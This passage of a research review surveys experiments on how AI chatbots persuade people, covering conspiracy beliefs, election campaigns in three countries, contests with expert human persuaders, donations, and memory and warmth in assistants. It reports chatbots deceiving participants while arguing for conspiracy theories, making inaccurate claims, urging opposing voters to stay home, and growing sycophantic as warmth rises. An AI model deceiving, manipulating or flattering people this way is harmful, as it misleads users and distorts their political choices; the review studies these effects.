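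In the first experiment, with 774 believers, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did (95 percent interval 13.8 to 19.7). Belief fell by 21 percent in the treated group and 1 percent in the control group. About 27 percent of the treated group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points, and belief in the treated group fell by 19 percent.

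Two months later, average belief had barely changed from its level just after the conversation. Even if the 14 percent of people who did not return had gone back to their original belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points. The UK conversations about policy, by contrast, lost about 60 percent of their effect in one month. This may be because people constantly hear new arguments about public policy but seldom hear anything new about the moon landings.

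The size of these effects is a poor guide to political persuasion. Most of the theories were false, so the evidence supported the model's arguments, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true. Facts could not settle in the same way whether Carol should support a basic income. Beliefs that mattered more to people were also harder to change. Among those who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was only 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4).

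The experiments also did not test whether tailoring caused the effect, because they compared a tailored conversation with no persuasion. Costello and colleagues point out that earlier efforts against conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, while their own experiments had effects of 1.15 and 0.79. But much of the earlier work had other aims, such as making people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general, and did not use a language model. The larger effects could come from better evidence as easily as from tailoring.

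### Removing one ingredient at a time

To find the cause, Costello, Pennycook and Rand later ran two experiments with 2,193 people in total, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026). In the first, they repeated the original conversation with GPT-4 and changed one feature at a time. They told some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and others that they were entering a debate. In other versions, they instructed the model to inform rather than persuade, to halve the length of its replies, or to persuade without any evidence or reasoning.

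The effect weakened substantially only when the model could not use evidence and reasoning. The model still told participants in that condition that their theory was false, so its verdict alone was not enough to produce the full effect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, also found that the conversations worked when participants thought the AI was a human. Deference to a seemingly neutral machine is therefore unlikely to explain much of the effect.

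The first experiment in *Just the Facts* was too small to rule out modest contributions from the other features. The researchers chose its size to detect a change that halved the effect, and most of the altered versions had only about 130 participants. The experiment would probably have missed a feature responsible for a fifth of the effect.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether the conversation itself was necessary. It assigned 336 people to the usual conversation, 364 to a single message and 203 to a conversation about something unrelated. The single message also reduced belief, and its effect was not substantially weaker than that of the usual conversation. But the model had read each person's reasons before writing the message, so the experiment removed the back-and-forth and kept the tailoring. For people who have already written down what they think, one good answer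 may produce most of the effect.

Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". Both experiments strongly support the claim that evidence matters. They don't show how closely it has to match a person's own reasons, because neither experiment gave anyone a general rebuttal of their theory.

The method can also promote falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots that argued for a theory could persuade people it was true. Some chatbots deceived participants, and the researchers then used a second AI conversation to correct the false claims.

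### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tested chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants chose the issue that mattered most to them and wrote down why it mattered and what they thought of the candidates' positions. Half of the Americans did the same for a personal quality, such as integrity. The chatbot then argued for one of the two leading candidates over three rounds, usually after receiving this text and the person's voting intention and candidate preference.

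The table shows the gap between people who talked with a chatbot that argued for one candidate and those whose chatbot argued for the rival. Candidate preference runs from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other). The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots with the standard instructions.

| Election | Participants in the experiment | Gap in candidate preference (95% interval) | Gap in stated vote, percentage points |
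|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The 10-point gaps combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so one conversation produced about half that change. In Canada, the chatbot for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, moved preferences 4.6 points toward him, and the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, moved them 5.2 points toward him. The Polish chatbots each moved preferences by 5.2 points. A campaign with the only chatbot would therefore gain about 5 points. By the same reasoning, the two American chatbots moved preferences by about 1.4 points each on average. That is more than the 0.8 points Hewitt and colleagues found for an average advertisement in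 the 2020 presidential race, though the two studies used different scales.

The effect may have been smaller in the United States because people had already firmly made up their minds about Trump and Harris. The statistical model, based mainly on people's starting preferences, explained 94 percent of the variation in their final preferences there, compared with 79 percent in the other two countries. But the experiments also used different chatbots, and the American one took place months earlier.

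Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the American chatbots had their largest effects on people who initially opposed the candidate. This is partly because a voter who starts at 98 out of 100 can rise only 2 points. Conversations about policy also worked better (a gap of about 3.8 points) than conversations about personality (about 2 points).

The effects were largest on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic drugs. Among 99 people who initially strongly opposed it, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale (6.0 to 23.7), compared with a conversation about cats and dogs. A chatbot arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points among 209 strong supporters. Among people with less extreme initial views, support was 22.7 points higher after talking with the chatbot for the measure than after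 talking with the one against it. Ballot measures carry no party label, and Kalla and Broockman give this as the reason ordinary campaigns also do better on them.

A referee who reviewed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an earlier version of the paper, worried that people might only be conceding a point or two, such as moving from 100 to 98. Changes in how people said they would vote help address this concern. After conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4 points. Nobody checked how the participants actually voted.

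The American chatbots also encouraged supporters of the candidate they promoted to vote, and gave the other candidate's supporters reasons to stay at home, such as the argument that one vote makes no difference. The supporters who were encouraged to vote rated their likelihood of voting 2 to 3 points higher afterwards. Discouraging the other candidate's supporters had no detectable effect.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but the instructions in the American experiment described the AI as neutral and the purpose as seeing how humans and AI interact. The researchers explained the chatbot's real instructions afterwards. The American result is therefore not clear evidence of how AI affects people who knowingly agree to be persuaded, although telling people about the AI's goal made little difference in *Just the Facts*.

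### How much lasted for a month

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent answered. The researchers estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained. To get this figure, they compared how far each person was from their starting preference right after the conversation and a month later.

This method can count ordinary inconsistency as lasting persuasion. Suppose someone whose real view is 30 carelessly answers 35 the first time, then 30 after the conversation and 30 again a month later. The analysis treats this as a 5-point change that lasted in full, although the chatbot changed nothing. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, but that does not solve the problem because the error is in the first answer.

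Comparing the two randomly assigned groups a month later avoids the problem. About 26 percent of the original gap remained, or roughly 0.7 points, which could easily have been chance. In their stated votes, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose her (0.4 to 5.5), but support for Trump did not differ. Some of the effect may have lasted, but the evidence is much weaker than for conspiracy beliefs.

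### A chatbot told to ignore what people said

The first evidence on personalization in these experiments came from classifying the conversations afterward. Two language models rated how much each American conversation used each of 27 strategies, and the researchers checked which strategies were associated with larger changes of opinion. Personalized responses, politeness and factual arguments were among them. Another of the paper's referees objected that this was only a correlation and asked for an experiment that assigned the strategies at random.

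The objection is especially serious for the result on personalization. A chatbot can respond to someone's concerns only if that person reveals them, and people who write openly about their views may also be easier to persuade. Lin and colleagues left the strategy of answering objections out of the analysis for a similar reason, since its use depends on whether the person objects.

Lin and colleagues properly tested the effect of personalization in their Polish experiment. They randomly assigned 518 people to chatbots that did not receive the participants' written reasons and were told not to adapt to their concerns, questions or background. The chatbot briefly acknowledged each message and then returned to arguments meant for everyone. In one reply, it thanked the participant for the chance to compare the candidates, then praised Rafał Trzaskowski's record as mayor of Warsaw and his support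 for the European Union.

The table compares the versions tested in Poland. Each figure is the gap in candidate preference between people who talked with a chatbot supporting Trzaskowski and people who talked with one supporting his rival, Karol Nawrocki.

| Instructions | Gap, in points | Change from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: tailored and factual | 9.9 | |
| No personalization | 8.4 | −1.6 (−6.0 to +2.9) |
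| No advice on how to persuade | 8.1 | −1.8 (−6.3 to +2.7) |
| No facts or reasoning | 2.2 | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |

Without personalization, the chatbots had about 84 percent of the effect they had with it. The difference could be due to chance, and the uncertainty interval is wide enough that personalization might have contributed more than half of the effect or slightly reduced it. Similarly, removing personalization did not clearly reduce the effect on stated votes for either candidate.

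Personalization had a clear benefit only for turnout among Trzaskowski's supporters. His personalized chatbot raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points relative to Nawrocki's, while the unpersonalized version did not. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the estimate was in the opposite direction, so the benefit may be a chance result among many comparisons.

This test removes more than the UK experiments did, because the chatbot could not learn someone's reasons during the conversation and then answer them. It may even exaggerate the value of tailoring, since people who tell a chatbot what worries them may be irritated when it talks about something else, a problem leaflets don't have. The instructions also dropped the standard advice to use analogies and answer counterarguments, which may explain some of the small loss.

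The version with no advice on persuasion still had each person's reasons, preferences and likelihood of voting. It did no better than the unpersonalized version, and it sometimes used the information clumsily. One reply told a participant that their "89/100 chance of voting" showed they understood how important the choice was.

Forbidding facts made the chatbots far less persuasive. They still had everything the person had written, but were told not to use evidence, counterarguments or appeals to reason. In Poland they lost 78 percent of their effect. In the same test in Canada, the gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points. Without facts, one Canadian chatbot compared Carney to a ship's captain in a storm and then to a gardener. The Polish chatbot arguing for Nawrocki moved his own supporters 3.3 points toward Trzaskowski.

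Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, attributes chatbots' persuasive power to the amount of information they provide, not to tailoring. The Polish and Canadian results mostly support this. Conversations with facts but no personal reasons persuaded people nearly as much as conversations with both, and personal reasons without facts had little effect. But the instructions that banned facts also banned reasoning, so the results do not show that providing more facts is what persuades people.

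The chatbots' claims were not always accurate. According to Vargiu and Nai, chatbots for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. In the United States, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris chatbot on a 0 to 100 accuracy scale.

### Which belief to answer

Better evidence for tailoring comes from an experiment that used facts throughout but varied which belief they addressed. Political scientists have long known that information often corrects people's beliefs without changing their attitudes. For example, someone may accept that crime has fallen and still want tougher sentences. Velez, Liu and Clifford (2026) argue in *When Information Affects Attitudes* that this happens because the corrected belief was not the one supporting the attitude.

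Language models asked people about issues they cared about deeply and identified the belief each person described as central to their view (the "focal" belief). Each participant then received, at random, a factual argument against the focal belief, a factual argument against a relevant belief they had not mentioned (a "distal" belief), or a placebo text. For Carol, the focal argument would explain what a basic income would do to Social Security, and the distal argument might present evidence on whether people would stop working.

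Both arguments weakened the beliefs they addressed, and these effects lasted at least a week. But arguments against the focal belief changed people's attitudes more, and for longer. Since a language model wrote the argument in both cases, the advantage came from targeting the focal belief. *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), an earlier study by Velez and Liu, took a similar approach, using experiments tailored to each person to test whether attitudes move in the direction of the evidence.

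The result shows that stated reasons help a persuader choose what to talk about, but it does not show that a tailored argument beats the best general one. The distal argument addressed a belief the person had passed over. A campaign would instead choose the general argument that persuades the most people, and for many of them that argument would also address their focal belief. Studies that compare extraverts' responses to a matched advertisement and to one written for introverts have the same limitation.

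### When a general argument is enough

These findings fit together if a good general argument already answers most people's reasons. In that case, the benefit of tailoring is roughly:

*gain from answering stated reasons = share of people whose main reason the general argument misses × extra effect of answering the main reason*

Suppose answering an opponent's main objection to a basic income moves them 8 points, and any other good argument moves them 5. A short text that answers only the most common main objection, held by 40 percent of opponents, would move opponents 6.2 points on average. Answering each person's own main objection would add 1.8 points, or 29 percent. A longer text could answer the three most common objections, which cover the main objection of 85 percent of opponents. If answering all three did not weaken each answer, the longer text would move opponents 7.55 points on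 average, and tailoring would add only 0.45 points, or 6 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they show how focal arguments can clearly beat distal ones while an unpersonalized chatbot does almost as well as a personalized one. A model can make several arguments in three rounds of conversation, and most voters' concerns about a well-known candidate are fairly predictable. Tailoring to stated reasons probably adds something in political conversations, but the best direct estimate, from Poland, is 1.6 points out of an effect of almost 10, and the true gain might be zero.

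The gain should be larger where people's reasons vary more or there is less room to answer them. Conspiracy theories are a likely case, because believers of the same theory may rely on very different evidence, and a general rebuttal may miss the evidence that a particular believer relies on. Carol is another likely case if few other opponents of a basic income share her worry about Social Security. A general argument would then probably leave that worry out, but a chatbot could answer it after she explained her view.

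## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

If chatbots change minds by making people feel understood, skilled human persuaders should be hard to beat. Comparing humans and AI in the same chat interface tests this, because both can respond to what the participant says. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, ran four such experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Three measured attitudes and the fourth measured donations to charity.

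### The contest

In the attitude experiments, British participants from Prolific rated one of ten policies from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Software randomly assigned them a human or AI persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All six were instructed to use many facts, the approach that had worked best in the earlier UK experiments.

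To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations, and 87 of the top performers took part in the main experiment. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with the AI, and competed for a £1,000 prize. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

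The table shows each group's persuasive effect and how far the AI was ahead, in points of agreement.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI moved agreement by about 12.9 points, so even the debaters' effect was less than two-thirds as large. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because skills learned on doorsteps are less useful in typed chat.

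No individual matched the AI either. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the first two experiments. The statistical method pulls individual estimates toward the group average, which guards against lucky results but could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

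An older test was much closer. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2 percent of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. But independent raters picked the winners, so the result doesn't measure opinion change, and the newer models may also be better.

### Coaching the debaters

Elite board game players have improved by studying the AI systems that beat them. To see whether debaters could do the same, the researchers invited 43 debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could talk with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and find out what the AI would have written at any point.

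After coaching, the debaters argued more like the AI. Their messages grew by 19 percent, and their fact-checkable claims rose by 54 percent, from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance (−0.5 to 2.5). The AI in the second experiment still beat them by 4.1 points.

### An AI slowed to human speed

The debaters could not match the AI's speed or length. They averaged 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. Over six replies, the AI would write about 1,800 words and a debater about 320.

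In the second experiment, the researchers therefore also tested an AI limited to human speed and length. Delaying its replies was easy, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Each day the researchers reset the target so that the average would end up near the debaters' 51 words:

*new target = (51 − share of conversations collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)*

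For example, if the AI had averaged 60 words per reply halfway through, its new target would have been (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. It ended up averaging 55 words per reply and taking 92 seconds, both slightly less than the coached debaters.

The slowed AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI (2.8 to 5.5) and made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Both were the same kind of AI with the same basic strategy, so this is strong evidence that the restrictions removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters.

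In an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* (2026), Hackenburg calls slowing AI down "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". It would be only a partial mitigation, because the slowed AI still moved agreement by about 9.7 points, or 70 percent of the unrestricted effect. That is about 5 points more than random laypeople did, although the two were tested in different experiments. Speed and length can therefore explain the AI's lead over coached champions, but only about half of its lead over laypeople.

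### What the restrictions changed

Participants rated their conversation partners on seven scales from 0 to 100. The slowed AI scored about 11.8 points lower than the unrestricted AI on both the strength of its arguments and how much participants had learned. It scored 6.8 points lower on how understood they felt and 6.4 points lower on enjoyment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restrictions mainly reduced the information people received, rather than the warmth of the conversation.

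That is the most natural reading, but the smaller drops also matter. People felt less understood by the slowed AI, so the test did not hold rapport constant. Ratings made after a conversation may also reflect how convinced people were. In the donation experiment, for example, the researchers told the AI to rely on one strategy, showing what a donation would achieve. Yet participants rated it above the human canvassers on all seven strategies they were asked about, and its biggest lead was in helping them make concrete plans to give.

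The researchers also changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered. Short replies leave out arguments, and slow ones might lose people's attention or give them time to think of objections. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to test one AI that sends short replies immediately and another that sends long replies slowly.

Another possible explanation is that people mistook the slowed AI for a person more often, and so resisted it more. It seemed more human by 7.5 points. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants talked with an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind.

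This probably explains little of the 4.2-point loss. Tomaino's participants discussed questions on which people have little reason to resist persuasion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. On political issues, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot posing as a human was as persuasive as the same chatbot introduced as an AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that written messages labeled as AI-written were about 1 point less persuasive than those labeled as human-written. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from Tomaino's result.

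### Is it the number of facts?

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Both human and AI groups persuaded more when they made more claims. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders shrank to about 1 point and was no longer clear. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. These results extend the link between information density and persuasion in the earlier UK experiments to human persuaders, although here too the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims.

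The coached debaters do not fit this pattern well. They made about 4.6 claims per conversation and the slowed AI made 12 in slightly shorter replies, but the two were equally persuasive. When the AI's claims fell by about two thirds, from 37 to 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points. If claims worked the same way for everyone, the further drop from 12 to the debaters' 4.6 should have lowered the effect by another 3 or 4 points. The debaters probably had some other advantage, such as picking more relevant arguments or connecting better with the other person.

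Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three ways more claims could persuade. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make a case look strong whatever it contains, or more claims might raise the chance that one addresses what matters to the listener. The last possibility would fit the small gains from personalization, since a chatbot that makes 37 claims for a basic income might well mention Social Security without knowing about Carol's worry, while a debater who makes three has to choose them much more carefully.

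The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among better-informed people (5.4 points). One would expect this if the AI persuaded people by telling them things they did not know. It used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead, so the lead did not come from sounding more certain.

Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion, and to people's sense of having learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Users therefore cannot tell from the conversation alone which kind of model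 they are talking to.

### What the contest shows about rapport

In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6). Persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories or listening when the other person seemed hard to convince, which would make those approaches look less effective. But if an approach were much more persuasive than facts, it would probably have shown some advantage across so many conversations.

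People who used deep canvassing and moral reframing did no better than those who relied on facts. This fits the earlier UK experiments, in which chatbots performed poorly with the same methods. Disbelief in a machine's empathy could explain the chatbots' performance, but it can't explain the result with human persuaders.

That evidence comes from strangers typing to each other for a quarter of an hour, unable to hear or see each other. Human canvassers have produced lasting changes in attitudes through long doorstep conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against friends, doctors and others whom people already trust. They also cite another experiment in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive, which is a reason not to expect too much from a richer setting.

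The chat software probably also limited the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and humans could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could give its volunteers a library of prepared answers. If the AI's lead comes from how much information it can deliver, such a library should narrow the gap more than coaching did.

### Donations and petitions

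People can agree with a policy without spending any money, so participants in the fourth experiment received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, and it was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

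Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI raised it by 21.3. The difference was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence per person. Slightly more people donated after talking with the AI (6.0 percentage points), but most of the difference came from larger gifts. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so the result does not show how much of the AI's advantage came from information and how much from rapport.

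Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a commentary for the research organization Forethought, objects that choices over fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real giving. A canvasser on the street normally asks for much more, and people can walk away. The participants, by contrast, had just received the money and were already taking part in a study. The experiment shows that AI can influence a real choice about a small sum, but not whether AI would beat the same canvassers at their usual job.

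Changing what people do may also take different methods from changing what they think. Several of the same researchers had tested this in two experiments, in which 14,779 people talked with an AI about causes such as protecting trees or ending child poverty and could then sign a real petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behavior. Giving people more information helped change their attitudes, but there was no sign that it led them to sign.

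One likely reason is that many people already supported these causes, so a chatbot could win a signature without changing anyone's mind. Someone who already wants to protect trees just needs to hear about the petition and be asked to sign it. A person can also accept a new argument but do nothing about it. The second of the two experiments compared eight strategies, including stirring up emotion, planning when and how to act, and asking for gradually larger commitments, and found only small differences between them. A chatbot's effect on an agreement scale is therefore a poor guide to how many people it would lead to sign, donate or vote.

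### Five to ten months later

The researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people gave new ratings, typically about ten months after their conversations. The table shows the effects among those who returned, in points of agreement.

| Persuader | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
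| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's effect had mostly faded, but the remaining effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4). An effect that lasts this long is also hard to explain as participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers had not planned this follow-up, but similar shares of people returned after talking with an AI and with a human, so dropout is unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

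The AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans', even though its long, rapid replies may have left people little time to think its arguments through. Under the elaboration likelihood model, less thought should have made the effect fade sooner. Its persistence is evidence against the idea that the AI had merely overwhelmed people for a quarter of an hour, but doesn't prove that they thought carefully about what it told them.

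The effect on donations did not last. When participants in that experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither those who had talked with the AI nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. Nobody has yet tested whether further conversations would have sustained either effect.

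## Memory, warmth and trust over repeated use

Participants in the chatbot experiments so far had never used the assistant before, and most talked with it only once. A defender of personalization could argue that this is the wrong test. Suppose Carol has used one assistant for a year to do her salon's accounts, answer difficult customers and organize her mother's care. The assistant keeps a record of all this, and its advice has usually been good. If she then asks it about a basic income, she may take its answer more seriously than a stranger's, as she would her accountant's. An experiment using ten-minute chats with an unfamiliar chatbot could not detect that effect, however many people took part.

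The argument assumes that memory makes people trust an assistant more, and that this trust makes its political arguments more persuasive. Roughly:

*gain through trust = rise in trust caused by memory × opinion change per point of trust*

If memory raised trust by 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and each point of trust added 0.1 points of opinion change, memory would add only 0.3 points of opinion change. Both effects have to be fairly large for memory to make a chatbot much more persuasive by raising trust.

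### What canvassers achieve with rapport

The best human precedent is deep canvassing, in which canvassers exchange personal stories with voters on the doorstep and listen without judgment. Broockman and Kalla tested it in South Florida in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), where 56 canvassers talked with 501 voters for about ten minutes each. The canvassers encouraged voters to see the world as a transgender person might, partly by recalling times when others had judged them for being different. A control group talked about recycling.

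According to Pacific Standard's *A Chat on the Porch Reduces Transphobia*, the conversations raised warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale for rating groups of people. The researchers surveyed voters four times, and the effect was still there after three months. For comparison, Broockman told WGBH in *Study finds deep conversations can reduce transgender prejudice* (2016) that Americans' opinion of gay people had improved by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

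Later effects were much smaller. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three more field experiments by Kalla and Broockman, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven places. PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, gives the effects as 0.08 standard deviations for attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants, and 0.08 and 0.04 for attitudes toward transgender people. If the standard deviation were 30 points on a 0 to 100 scale, these would be shifts of 2.4 and 1.2 points. The effect on attitudes toward immigrants lasted at least four months. Deep canvassing is impressive because it works on voters at home and its effects last, but the effects are not especially large.

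In the immigration experiment, canvassers had a detectable effect when they exchanged stories as well as arguments, but not when they used arguments alone. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) then compared three ways of using stories: asking voters to recall a similar experience of their own, asking them to describe what someone they know has been through, and telling them about the experiences of a person from the group facing prejudice. The evidence was strongest for the last, which the researchers call perspective-getting.

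Deep canvassing is a weaker precedent for a trusted assistant than it first appears. Hearing an immigrant's story gives a voter new information as well as a human connection. An AI has no life story of its own, and chatbots instructed to use deep canvassing did poorly in the UK experiments. The canvassers were also strangers who remembered nothing about the voters, so their success does not show that familiarity makes people easier to persuade.

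### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested at Google DeepMind whether memory brings people closer to an AI. They asked 992 people to talk with one for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on five consecutive days, about topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions:

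- an AI that kept nothing from one day to the next
- an AI that received summaries of the person's earlier conversations
- an AI that received a description of the person, which another model had written from a long survey about their life, personality and hobbies

People noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the AI. Average closeness ratings were 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. In all three groups, closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, and ratings of the AI's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. No group came back each day without talking to an AI, so some of the rise may reflect people getting used to the study.

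After the first session, personalization had made people less inclined to take the AI's advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But in that session the memory group's AI had nothing to remember yet, only instructions to personalize, so those instructions may have made its advice less appealing. The survey group's gap shrank by about 0.05 points per session, which would roughly halve it by the fifth day.

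Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without it, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate. In a task at the end of the study, people in the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. The researchers did not correct these exploratory results for multiple comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

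The extra details could make an assistant more persuasive even if trust does not change. An assistant that remembers Carol's worry about Social Security can answer it months later without asking her about it. But the UK chatbots often had people's reasons from the start, and personal data still added only 0.43 points to their effect. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure political persuasion, so their study cannot show whether details gathered over several days would add more.

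### A month with a warmer AI

Warmth has a much clearer effect than memory on how people feel about an AI. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its behavior. Adding the vector made the AI friendlier and more inclined to talk about itself, and subtracting it made the AI colder and more formal. They also randomly varied whether the AI remembered earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal problems or British policies.

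The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones, in points on 0 to 100 scales.

| Rating | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not clear) |

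Memory moved people's view of the AI from tool toward friend by only 3.0 points, and had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. People did notice the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. Even without memory, people rated the warmer versions 13.2 points more personalized than the colder ones, so some of their sense that an assistant knows them may come from its friendly manner.

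Some measures of rapport weakened with repeated use. In the first session, people found the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People's sense of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. People liked the moderately warm versions best and became most attached to them.

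A warm assistant may also be bad at changing minds. Kirk and colleagues tested their model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that it rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest. Those settings were more extreme than any in the month-long trial, but the trend suggests that a warmer assistant may fail to disagree with users, which it would have to do to persuade Carol to support a basic income.

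The trial's data could show more about politics than its first paper reports. About half the participants discussed British policies with an AI that argued for the policies, and rated their support before and after each conversation. The paper focuses on attachment and wellbeing, and Kirk and colleagues plan to report separately on other tasks that measured moral persuasion and donations to charity. Comparing the policy ratings of participants whose AI had memory with those of participants whose AI did not would directly test whether memory makes political arguments more persuasive.

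### Personal references and friendliness in one chat

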